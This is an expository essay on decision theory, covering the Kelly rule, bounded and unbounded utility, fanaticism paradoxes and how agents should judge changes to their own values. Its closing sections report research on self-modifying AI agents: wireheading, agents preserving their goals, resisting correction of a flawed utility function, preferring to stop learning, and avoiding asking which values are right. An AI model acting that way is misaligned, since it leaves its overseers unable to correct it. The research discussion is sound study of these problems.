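The card player can't choose a smaller stake, because every draw risks its whole life. If we apply the Kelly rule to its utility, counting death as 0, the rule forbids even one draw, however good the prize or rare the skulls. This keeps the player alive, but only by treating every chance of death as infinitely bad.

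The main argument for the rule is that a gambler lives through one sequence of bets, not the average of many parallel ones. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* defends growth over time with this argument, and notes that the calculation is mathematically equivalent to using a logarithmic utility function. It also objects that people can choose other utility functions to justify reckless behaviour.

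In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1971) attacked the belief that maximising growth also maximises expected utility, at least approximately, over a long series of bets. The Kelly rule replaces the agent's utility function with a logarithm. An agent who values every dollar equally prefers to stake everything, because the average is more than 250 times higher, while an agent more cautious than the logarithm prefers to stake less than 80 per cent.

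In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted in 2011), Samuelson admitted that over enough bets a Kelly gambler would almost certainly end up richer than "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But Ross (1999) reports that Samuelson thought a probability approaching 1 was too weak a basis for calling those tastes irrational.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends the Kelly rule in practice but agrees that it maximises only logarithmic utility and offers no guarantee. In a simulation of 700 bets, each with a 14 per cent advantage, 166 of 1,000 Kelly gamblers ended with more than 100 times their initial wealth, but the unluckiest gambler's wealth fell from 1,000 to 18. Ziemba quotes Harry Markowitz's reply that, with probability 1, the Kelly gambler eventually gets ahead and stays ahead for ever, so it is fair to say that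 the rule does better in the long run. Markowitz added that this need not settle what an investor with a finite life should do.

Samuelson's objection is especially strong in the card game, because Omega doubles VNM utility, which already reflects the player's attitude to risk. Taking the logarithm of that utility gives the player different preferences. Someone who refuses to play has a 99.82 per cent chance of doing better than someone who draws 60 cards, but that does not show that drawing is a mistake. Someone who saves one life for certain also has a 99 per cent chance of doing better than Carlsmith's gambler, and that does not show that the gamble is a mistake. A player who cares about how often it comes out ahead, as well as how much it wins or loses, may have good reason to stop, but it is rejecting the premise that it should maximise expected utility.

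## Whether utility can be doubled without limit

A player who draws for ever needs every star to double its utility, however high that utility already is. An honest Omega could not promise this to a player with bounded utility, meaning that there is a maximum utility no outcome can exceed. For example, if death has a utility of 0, the present life 1 and the best possible outcome 10, Omega cannot offer a doubling once the player's utility reaches 6, because no outcome has a utility of 12. In general, Omega cannot offer a doubling once the player's utility is more than halfway from the utility of death to the maximum.

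### A floor under survival

Drawing three stars raises this player's utility from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. With the simpler deck, it has a 72.9 per cent chance of surviving all three draws. A fourth doubling would need a prize worth 16, which is above the maximum, but Omega could still offer a smaller improvement. A 90 per cent chance of the maximum is worth 9, which is more than the 8 the player already has, so it would draw once more for that prize and then stop for good. Its chance of surviving all four draws is 65.6 per cent.

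In the 2009 discussion of the game, a commenter proved that no series of wagers, each attractive in itself, could almost surely kill a player with bounded utility. Another commenter had asked whether Omega could achieve this by offering worse odds and smaller prizes.

Let D be the utility of death, M the maximum, U₁ the utility of the present life, and Uₙ the utility of the player's life before wager n. Suppose the player survives that wager with probability sₙ. A maximiser accepts only if the wager is worth at least as much as refusing:

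sₙ × Uₙ₊₁ + (1 − sₙ) × D ≥ Uₙ

If every life in the series is better than death, this rearranges to

sₙ ≥ (Uₙ − D) / (Uₙ₊₁ − D)

The chance of surviving the whole series is the product of all the sₙ. When we multiply the fractions on the right, each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. No life is worth more than M, so

total chance of survival ≥ (U₁ − D) / (M − D)

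For the player in the example, no series of acceptable wagers, however long, can push the probability of survival below a floor of 10 per cent. Ten wagers could take it that low if each left the player alive with a probability of 79.4 per cent and multiplied its utility by about 1.26. Each wager would be barely acceptable, since it would leave the player's expected utility unchanged.

With a ceiling on utility, the player therefore refuses certain death, but it may still accept a very small chance of survival. If the maximum is 2⁶⁰ times as far above death as the present life is, the player takes 60 cards from the simpler deck and has a 0.18 per cent chance of living, just as it would with no ceiling. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* makes the same point about long shots in general, that a high enough ceiling still allows choices that look fanatical. A low ceiling makes the player extremely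 cautious. At 99.999 per cent of its maximum, it will refuse any gamble with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, even if it discovers that far more value is possible in the universe than it had thought.

A ceiling on utility also does not guarantee that a best plan exists. In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose utility cannot exceed $1. It can trade $0.50 for $0.75 the next day, then $0.75 for $0.875 the day after, and so on. Each trade is an improvement, but an agent that always trades never spends anything. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar case, in which an idealised learning agent should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. To ensure that a best policy exists, the paper requires utility to be continuous. Roughly, two histories that agree for long enough must have almost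 the same utility. Yudkowsky's example breaks this rule, because an agent that trades for many days and then spends gets almost $1, while an agent that trades for ever has the same history over those days but gets nothing.

Kosonen notes that standard axioms for maximising expected utility typically require utility to be bounded. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in its version for a finite set of outcomes, also gives a bounded function, since a finite set has a best member. The premise that Omega can always double the player's utility requires an endless supply of better outcomes.

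### Prizes that outrun caution

Diminishing returns from money do not remove the need for an upper limit on utility. The St. Petersburg game has an infinite average payment because each prize is twice as large as the one before but only half as likely. Daniel Bernoulli answered that utility grows only as the logarithm of money. Using logarithms to base 2, the prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the game has an expected utility of 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, the same as a certain $4.

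Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that this only deals with one set of prizes. If the game pays $4, $16, $256 and so on, with each prize the square of the one before, the base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. The same is true for any unbounded utility function, however concave, if the nth prize is large enough to have a utility of at least 2ⁿ.

Omega can use this method on the player with utility ln(V + 1), who stopped after nine doublings of V. Squaring V + 1 doubles its logarithm. If successive stars raise V + 1 from 2 to 4, then to 16, 256 and 65,536, the player's utility doubles each time and it has no reason to stop.

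### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* describes prizes of this kind, measured in years of life. The player starts with an 80 per cent chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20 per cent chance of dying within an hour. For a penny, Omega will raise the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years and multiply the chance of living that long by 0.999999, to 79.99992 per cent. Even if the player's utility is only the logarithm of its lifespan, the prize's utility rises from 10^10 to 10^(10^10).

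Omega then repeats the trade for free, each time replacing the lifespan with ten raised to the power of that lifespan. After about 2.3 billion trades, the player has 1 chance in 10^1000 of a lifespan written as a tower of 2,302,360,800 tens, each the exponent of the one below it. Omega offers to restore the original gamble for another penny, and the player pays, having now spent two cents to return to the gamble it started with.

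Wei Dai had already argued that anyone with unbounded utility for lifespan must prefer a minuscule chance of some enormously long life to an 80 per cent chance of a long one. Yudkowsky added a series of small trades that leads from the 80 per cent chance to the minuscule one. Someone who likes every trade but rejects the final gamble has circular preferences. Yudkowsky found the dilemma confusing.

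One reader advised refusing at some arbitrary step, because human motivations aren't consistent anyway. But Omega then gives anyone who stops an 80 per cent chance of a life whose length is written as a tower of about ten tens, and offers to replace that length with a tower of tens whose height is the value of the first. In exchange, the chance of survival falls from 80 to 79.999999992 per cent. Someone who has already accepted far worse terms will find this hard to refuse, and it starts another series of offers.

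A player with bounded utility has a principled reason to stop at some point. Once the utility of its promised lifespan is within a millionth of the maximum, no further increase in lifespan can justify multiplying the chance of survival by 0.999999. The floor on the chance of survival applies here too. If 10^(10^10) years already gives half the maximum utility, the original gamble is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the maximum, so no series of acceptable trades can reduce the chance of survival below 40 per cent.

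### Timidity or recklessness

Refusing such a trade also has a drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. His next ticket gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, you have less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10^50,000 years. If you had stopped after ten trades, you would have had a 99 per cent chance of ten billion years.

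Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of gambles must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. They define these properties for payoffs with no upper limit, such as years of happy life.

- A theory is timid if, however strictly we define "close together", there are some payoff x and two positive, close-together probabilities p > q for which x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q.
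- A theory is reckless if, for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is some finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for certain.
- A theory is non-transitive if it ranks some gamble A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

The proof follows the devil's method, starting with a guaranteed payoff. If the theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. A finite number of slight falls can bring the probability down to any positive level. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the guaranteed payoff, so the theory is reckless.

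A maximiser is reckless if Omega can always double its utility, and timid if its utility has a ceiling. If value is unbounded, some payoff is more than 1/p times as good as x, so a chance p of that payoff is better than x for certain. If value is bounded and p is small enough, no payoff is good enough to make the gamble better than x.

Caution about risk isn't enough to prevent recklessness. Under Buchak's rule, a player that cubes probabilities gives a one in a thousand chance a weight of one in a billion. It will take that chance only for a prize more than a billion times as good as what it has, but such a prize exists if its utility is unbounded.

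Beckstead and Thomas argue that when value depends on how many people live well, timidity implies that events in remote regions of space and time, which we cannot influence, can determine what we should do. As a constructed example, suppose that N happy lives have a value of N/(N + 100), which never reaches 1. In an otherwise empty universe, creating ten happy lives for certain has a value of 0.0909, and an even chance of creating 21 or none has an expected value of 0.0868, so the certain ten are better. But if 1,000 happy people already live in a distant galaxy, the gamble is better, at 0.90994 against 0.90991, even though the choice should not depend on how many people live there.

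A lower limit on value is even harder to accept. Further years of happiness might matter less and less to someone who has already had many, but further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. With a lower limit, a person could reject a deal because it made some suffering slightly more likely, even though it greatly reduced how long they might suffer.

Beckstead and Thomas show that, under a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, is better than any guaranteed finite payoff. They also argue that doubt about recklessness gives little protection, because an agent that handles its uncertainty about theories of value by maximising expected utility will be reckless if it gives reckless theories any credence at all.

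### Long shots and distant planets

Some philosophers accept recklessness. Hayden Wilkinson defended it in 2022 under the name "fanaticism", and Kosonen presents a simplified version of one of his arguments. Its premises are stochastic dominance and the principle that uncertainty about distant places we can't affect should not change what we ought to do.

A made-up example shows how they combine. You can create one happy life for certain or take a 19 per cent chance of creating ten. You don't know how many happy people live on a distant planet. There are none if your gamble would succeed. If it would fail, there are between one and nine, and each number has an overall probability of 9 per cent. The table gives the chance of each total number of happy lives across both places.

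| Total happy lives | Chance if you choose the certain life | Chance if you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 9 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 19% |

The gamble moves a 10 per cent chance from the worst total to the best, so it stochastically dominates one life for certain. If the distant planet should make no difference, the gamble is also better without it. The same construction works for a one in a million chance if the prize is slightly more than a million lives.

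Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied in 2024 that these premises conflict once we allow gambles with infinitely many possible results. Suppose one St. Petersburg game produces 2ⁿ happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss n, and another produces 2ⁿ − 1. Dominance ranks the first game above the second. If we can ignore what happens elsewhere, playing the better game both on Earth and on the distant planet should be better than playing the worse game in both places.

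But we can link the games so that the totals are identical. Suppose a dime decides n for both places. The better game pays 2ⁿ in each place, for a total of 2 × 2ⁿ. In the worse game, a penny also decides which place gets a single happy life, and the other place gets 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Each place, taken separately, still has the chances that the worse game should give it. Yet the total is always 2 × 2ⁿ, as with the better game, so the pair that should be worse is just as good.

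Wilkinson's reply, also from 2024, restricts the principle about distant places to gambles whose results are independent of what happens there. This blocks the linked games, and the restricted principle still leads to recklessness by a different argument. It is less clear whether there is any reason for the restriction apart from avoiding the contradiction. In 2021, Zachary Goodsell used another St. Petersburg game to argue against the attractive idea that two prospects are equally good overall if they offer every possible person the same chances.

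### When expected utility has no value

Unbounded utility also causes trouble before Omega makes any offer. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that sends a number to an unknown environment and receives a number back. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has observed, with a computable positive lower bound on each probability. Its utility depends on the number it receives. If that utility is computable and unbounded, its expected value does not converge.

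This happens because short programs can produce extremely large numbers. As we examine more programs, the largest output so far exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. The agent's probabilities can't shrink fast enough to offset this, because they have a computable lower bound. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each contribute at least 1, in absolute size, to the expected utility sum, so it cannot converge to a finite value.

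The later paper *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves a result for an agent that keeps interacting with its environment. If the agent's utility is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. A card player in this position can't choose by comparing expected utilities as usual, since 1.8 times an infinite expected utility is still infinite.

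The proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. The proof doesn't cover a player who cares about how its family is really doing, though that player's expected utility may still fail to converge. He also suggests considering fewer hypotheses or using an uncomputable utility function, but thinks bounded utility may be the simplest remedy.

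In 1999, Vann McGee turned the difficulty into a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. *Trust in Bayes* explains that his argument requires utility to be unbounded, but doesn't require any single outcome to be infinitely good. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers the following bets, with amounts in units of utility.

| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
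|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 10 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

The series continues this way, with each loss 1 greater than the previous bet's gain. An agent that accepts every bet loses exactly 1 whichever toss comes up tails first. If tails first comes on toss 3, for example, the agent gains 9 from the second bet and loses 10 on the third. Yet the expected gains of the bets add up to 0.5. An agent that stops after finitely many bets doesn't face a guaranteed loss, because it might win the last one. The stakes roughly double each time, so the series is impossible if utility is bounded.

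Arntzenius and colleagues treat these bets much as they treat Eve's apple. An agent that chooses all its bets together can reasonably turn down some favourable ones, but an agent that decides one bet at a time and can't bind itself will still lose.

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming that preferences are transitive or can be represented by numbers. He assumes an endless sequence of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. The player would then give up any of them for an even chance of the next prize or death. Omega's stars supply such a sequence if each one slightly more than doubles the player's utility. He also assumes that replacing every possible result of a gamble with something better improves the whole gamble, even when there are infinitely many results.

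One gamble gives a 1/2 chance of death, a 1/4 chance of the present life, a 1/8 chance of the first prize, a 1/16 chance of the second, and so on. A second gamble replaces each result with an even chance of death or the next result in the sequence, which for death is the present life. Every replacement is an improvement, so the second gamble should be better. But it also gives a 1/2 chance of death, a 1/4 chance of the present life, a 1/8 chance of the first prize, and so on. The two gambles are identical, so the player must prefer the original gamble to itself.

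If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, Christiano needs only the weaker assumption that a mixture of gambles all worse than some outcome is worse than that outcome, and likewise for better. He constructs a mixture that alternates good and bad outcomes, each more than twice as important as the last. These can be grouped so that every part of the mixture is worse than a neutral outcome, or regrouped so that every part is better, so the assumption implies that the same mixture is both worse and better than the neutral outcome.

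Several readers replied that a player can have unbounded utility if its beliefs never include gambles of this kind. The chance of winning a prize would have to fall quickly enough, as the prize grows, to keep expected utility finite. Christiano doubts that realistic beliefs meet this condition, since his own expectation of how many happy people there could be seems to diverge in the same way as the expected value of the St. Petersburg game. In the card game, the player also has to believe that Omega can deliver the promised utility.

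Christiano thinks that giving up unbounded utility is the easiest solution, but acknowledges that people may not be free to reject their own preferences. In a comment below his essay, he quoted an earlier reply to McGee: "The utility function is not up for grabs." A proof about infinite gambles doesn't stop somebody from wanting more life without limit, but it gives them a reason to doubt that maximising expected utility can represent everything they want.

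Russell and Yoaav Isaacs raised a related objection in 2021. For a reckless agent, the St. Petersburg game is better than any prize it can yield. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for a version with slightly larger prizes. After learning what it has won, it would pay $100 to swap the prize for a new ticket to the ordinary game. If it foresees this, it will pay $50 now to prevent the swap, even though it could keep its ticket for free by declining every offer. Russell and Isaacs still allow some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. Their alternative allows a sequence of bounded utilities, with the more important ones taking priority. A player might then value heaven above any length of ordinary life, but Omega could not keep doubling any one of these utilities forever.

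### Ignoring small chances

Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. If the threshold is one in a million, a player who judges each ticket by its total chance of working would accept 13,808 of the devil's trades and refuse the next, because its chance would fall just below the threshold. It is odd that this 0.1 per cent reduction should matter so much when thousands of identical reductions did not.

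The proposal helps even less with Omega's cards. A plan to draw 132 cards from the simpler deck has less than a one in a million chance of success, so the player rejects it. But if the player decides card by card, each draw has a 90 per cent chance of success, and no probability is small enough to ignore. Discounting can make matters worse in the Lifespan Dilemma, because the first trade adds a risk of less than one in a million, and a player who ignores that risk has even more reason to accept. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recognises the difficulty and tries to resolve the deathbed paradox by discounting twice, assuming that each change in probability is itself below the threshold. The player still needs to judge the series as a whole.

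Christiano objects that ignoring small chances violates dominance even for finite gambles. Mixing two gambles can push the probability of one of their results below the threshold and reverse the player's preference. Kosonen argued in 2024 that players who ignore small chances are also vulnerable to money pumps. A variant that Frank Hong discussed the same year tells agents to set aside whatever they know won't happen and then maximise expected utility. This excludes a long shot only if the player can know in advance that it will fail, which is doubtful when Omega has told them the exact odds.

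Christian Tarsney's 2020 proposal uses no threshold and requires only that an agent's preferences respect stochastic dominance. With enough background uncertainty about how good the world is, an option with higher expected utility comes to dominate the alternatives, but this happens less readily when its advantage depends on a tiny chance of a huge prize. The rule could therefore require a player who cares greatly about uncertain matters outside the game to draw one card from the simpler deck, but allow them to refuse a plan to draw 60.

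## Changing the world or changing the measure

When utility has a ceiling, there may be no outcome good enough to double the player's utility, but Omega might try to keep its promise by changing the player instead. Suppose death has a utility of 0, the player's life 6 and the best possible outcome 10. Omega could replace the player's utility function with one that gives the same life a utility of 12. Or it could alter any record the player keeps of how well its life is going.

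"I will double your utility" can be an offer of a better world, a new utility function, or a higher reading on whatever records the score. A maximiser can judge all three with the utility function it has when it decides whether to accept.

| What Omega changes | What the player needs to work out | When a maximiser accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The world | How far above death the present function puts the new world | At better than even odds, if the distance really doubles |
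| The utility function | What the player would do with the new function, and how good the present function makes the results | If those results are good enough to justify the risk of death |
| The record | Whether the present function gives the record any value | Only if it does, or if the change has other good effects |

For a new function, let u be the present function, v the new one and p the chance of winning. A maximiser accepts if

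p × u(what happens if I live on with v) + (1 − p) × u(death) > u(what happens if I stay as I am)

The new function matters here only because it affects what the player will do later. All the utilities come from u.

Omega might change only the record of utility. Suppose a collector has 100 stamps and a counter that displays the total. If Omega makes the counter show 200, the collector still has 100 stamps, so the change isn't worth any risk. It may do harm if the collector believes the counter and stops collecting. A collector who cared only about the number on the counter should take the offer more seriously, because a higher number would improve the world by that collector's standards.

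### Replacing the function

Suppose first that Omega doubles every value of the function. The player's life goes from 6 to 12 and the best possible outcome from 10 to 20, but only the unit has changed, so the player will make the same choices as before. Winning is therefore worth 6 by the present function, the same as refusing, and a one in ten chance of death reduces the value of the gamble to 5.4. A maximiser would refuse even if the chance of death were one in a million. The answer might differ if larger numbers came with stronger feelings, so that the player enjoyed the same breakfast twice as much, but then Omega would also be changing something in the world that the player may value.

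A non-linear change is easier to overlook. Suppose Omega squares the player's utility function, and the player later has to choose between an outcome at 6 and an even chance of 10 or 0.

| Function | The certain outcome | The gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | The certain outcome |
| Squared | 36 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | The gamble |

Squaring keeps the order of the outcomes, so the player still makes the same choices when nothing is uncertain, and an ordinal description of it would show no change. But the player now takes a gamble that leaves it 1 worse off by its present function. Arrow's squared scale did no harm because he changed the decision rule to match, whereas here the player goes on maximising the expectation of whatever function it has.

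The size of the loss depends on which gambles the player will meet. If the present and new functions would lead to the same choice on every one, the player loses nothing. But a competent maximiser can't expect the change to improve its own later choices, as judged by the present function, because it would already have made the best ones without the change. A new function can be worth having only for some other reason, such as other agents rewarding the player for having it.

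In the last case, the new function ranks outcomes differently. In a hypothetical example, an agent values only stamps and expects to end up with 100 of them. Omega offers to make it value only paper clips, after which it would end up with 1,000 clips and 20 stamps. The agent judges the offer by its present function and refuses, because 20 stamps are worse than 100.

An agent that followed the rule "maximise whatever score I will have then" would compare 100 with 1,000 and accept. But one could equally give each clip a hundredth of a point, with or without adding 95 to the total.

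| How the agent judges the offer | Refusing | Accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present function, one point per stamp | 100 | 20 | Refuse |
| Future score, one point per clip | 100 | 1,000 | Accept |
| Future score, a hundredth of a point per clip | 100 | 10 | Refuse |
| Future score, a hundredth of a point per clip, plus 95 | 100 | 105 | Accept |

The three clip functions describe the same future agent. Its preferences don't determine how many stamps a clip is worth, because two VNM functions have no common unit or zero. So the rule yields no definite choice until someone supplies a common scale. Rescaling the present function does not cause this problem.

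### Gandhi and the experience machine

The usual example of a change to refuse is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. When he decides whether to take it, he doesn't want anyone to die and can see that the pill would lead to deaths, so he refuses. He refuses even though he might be very satisfied with his life after taking it, since his new desire would be easy to satisfy.

Gandhi's refusal to become a murderer needn't be absolute. *Proper value learning through indifference*, an online essay, describes a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a donation to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. The donor should be willing to switch to Oxfam if somebody else gives the foundation £9, because the donor values £10 to Oxfam as much as £1 to the foundation. According to the essay, a Gandhi who judges acts by their consequences would also accept the change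 if he were compensated enough. The compensation he needs is the difference, by his current values, between what he would do as he is and what he would do as a murderer.

Suppose he would otherwise save 200 lives, and as a murderer he would take 50. To break even, he needs somebody else to save 250 lives in exchange. The stamp collector needs 80 extra stamps. If the offer also carries a one in ten chance of death, which would leave the collector with no stamps, the number needed rises to just over 91, since 0.9 × (20 + 91.1) is about 100.

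Many people would think that Gandhi should refuse even if Omega promised to save 251 lives. The rule allows him to refuse if his present utility function gives weight to what he becomes as well as to the number of deaths, but it doesn't determine how much weight that should be.

Nozick's experience machine raises a different problem, because people who enter it need not change what they value. They still want real friends and achievements, and they believe they have them. The machine alters the evidence they use to judge how well their lives are going, much as Omega altered the counter. Whether to enter depends on whether one values anything besides experiences, and judging by the present function can't settle whether one should value anything else. Judging that way does show that we can't argue for the machine from its users' satisfaction, because they would be dissatisfied if they knew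 the facts.

### Welcome changes

Some changes of desire are easier to accept than the one Gandhi's pill would cause. Suppose you prefer apples to chocolate and chocolate to bananas, and a harmless pill would make bananas your favourite. If there were plenty of bananas and no apples, you might well take it. Maximising your future score would explain this choice, but your present utility function explains it just as well if you want snacks for enjoyment, since the pill only changes which snack you enjoy. Hardly anyone would take a pill that stopped them caring about their family if they would then get $100 and their family would die, although that pill would also leave them content.

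A new desire can also help people get what they already want. A would-be diplomat who finds foreign policy dull may benefit from developing an interest in it, because people tend to read more about a subject when they enjoy it than when they have to force themselves. A perfect maximiser would not need the interest, because it would do the reading anyway.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) collects harder cases. Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He probably will if he spends more time with her. Some people would say that a utility function you want to change was never your real one. Giang's complete utility function would include his wishes about his own character, and it may give him good reason to see more of Gail.

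This doesn't work so well if the present self has no such wish. Pettigrew had been trying for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued his time with friends, and he had seen some of them come to value time with their children more. If his present values favoured staying childless and his values as a parent would favour having adopted, which should he use? In *Nudging for changing selves*, he follows L. A. Paul in calling experiences that change our values "personally transformative", and Edna Ullmann-Margalit in calling the decisions that lead to them "big decisions".

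The later self's approval doesn't settle the matter. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein point out that people who were nudged into such an experience may think the nudge legitimate only because it changed their values. Gandhi would also approve of the pill afterwards. In a more realistic example from Pettigrew's book, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. She can become pregnant now or wait three months until the danger has passed. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love that particular child so much that she is glad she didn't, but that is a poor reason not to wait.

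Sometimes the later self will disapprove of either choice. Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present standards, but writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. By her present standards, she should write it, unless she minds the regret too much.

Judging choices by the present utility function is less appealing when it lets a person's earlier self overrule the later one for many years. Suppose Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but he knows that after he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. By his present values, he should sign because he would later change his mind. It isn't obvious why those values should decide what happens to his money after he retires.

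### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person as a group of selves with different values, and to give each self some weight in the decision. His main example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now gives the police job a utility of 3 and the conservation job 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and would give that job a utility of 10. If she chose conservation, her values would stay as they are. Let α be the weight of her present self and 1 − α the weight of her future self, ignoring past selves. The two jobs are then worth

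Police: 3α + 10(1 − α)

Conservation: 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If she judges by her present function alone, α is 1 and she chooses conservation.

This calculation compares the utilities of two selves, which was also the mistake in the stamps and clips example. If we halve the police officer's utilities, the police job is worth 5 − 2α, and Aneri should choose conservation whenever her present self has any weight. If we add 10 to them, she should join the police unless her present self has more than 15/17 (about 88 per cent) of the weight. The added constant matters because the self who values police work will exist only if she joins.

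Pettigrew accepts that he needs a common zero as well as a common unit, and he thinks he can have both because he is a realist about utility, which he takes to be the strength of a person's desires. He then considers several ways of lining up two selves' scales:

- Give each self's worst outcome 0 and its best 1. Someone with a dark imagination would then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by thinking up worse tortures.
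- Find two outcomes that both selves value equally. This fails for Aneri, because a full description of any outcome includes her job, and her view of both jobs has changed. It even affects chocolate ice cream, since the police officer eats hers as a contented police officer.
- Imagine being each self in turn, and compare. Paul argues that people can't imagine a transformed self well enough to do this.

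His own proposal is to compare how much a person's valuation of an outcome has changed with an old difference in value between outcomes. Suppose Aneri used to value one outcome at 5 and another at 3, and now judges that the lower one has fallen by as much as the old gap between them. It must now be at 1 on her old scale. A second judgement of this kind, about another outcome, would be enough to fix both the zero and the unit.

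If people can make such judgements reliably, the case against maximising a future score can no longer rest on the lack of a common scale. But a common scale doesn't make the result attractive. Suppose Gandhi gives his peaceful life a utility of 5 and a life of murder −95, but as a murderer he would give the life of murder 10. On Aneri's formula, he should refuse the pill unless his present self has less than about 5 per cent of the weight. If the murderer would instead give that life 2,000, Gandhi should take the pill unless his present self has more than about 95 per cent of the weight. The answer then depends on how to set the weights, which Pettigrew discusses in the second half of his book. It seems reasonable to give the future self some weight in choices about adoption or a new career, where neither set of values is monstrous, but it is much harder to see why Gandhi should give the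 murderer any.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A maximiser that can change its own utility function may not need Omega to do it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved when such an agent would make the change. At each step of their model, the agent chooses an action and the utility function it will have next. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, once for every step into the future.

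They compare three agents. All three maximise expected utility, but they differ in how they evaluate the future.

| Agent | Judges future steps by | Expects its later actions to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Its present plan | Chooses a function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present function | Its present plan, even after a change | Doesn't care whether it changes itself |
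| Realistic | Its present function | Whatever plan it will really have then | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example is a chess program that discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The command gives the hedonistic agent a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. If γ is 0.9, the total is 10, whereas an agent averaging 0.5 per step by playing chess would have a total of 5. The hedonistic agent uses the command and then has no reason to win at chess. The realistic agent foresees that the command would make it play badly, which is a loss by its present utility function, so it doesn't use the command.

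The ignorant agent is in danger for another reason. It uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It therefore sees no difference between leaving its circuits alone and damaging them.

The hedonistic agent follows the rule of maximising one's future score. In this model the rule does determine which choice is best, because every utility function has the same limits, 0 and 1. These limits provide a common scale much like the one Pettigrew rejects. Without an upper limit, the agent could always choose a function with larger numbers, so no choice would be best.

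Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal plan, every plan it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function, in the course of events that actually occurs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that change themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues also allow changes that leave the agent no better off, such as halving every value of its utility function, and prove that these are harmless. Both results support an argument by Steve Omohundro (2008) that a capable agent will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later selves share them.

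The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each change would affect it, and that its utility does not depend on which utility function it has. Giang doesn't meet the second condition, because he cares about his own values, so the theorem doesn't imply that he should avoid Gail. The theorem also doesn't rule out something like an experience machine. A chess program that values the reward signal itself may still tamper with the chessboard software to get a higher reward, without changing its utility function. Everitt and colleagues call this wireheading, and distinguish it from self-modification.

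Keeping one's goals also has a drawback if the goals are bad. The realistic agent will resist attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function, and if its designers meant the function to improve as it learned, the agent will prefer to stop learning.

### Making the agent indifferent

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It gives each view a probability of one half, and it can make one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which view is right first, and it will adopt the answer. If it asks, it has an even chance of going on to make one cake, worth 0.5 × 1 by its present mixture of values, or cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3. The average is 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask.

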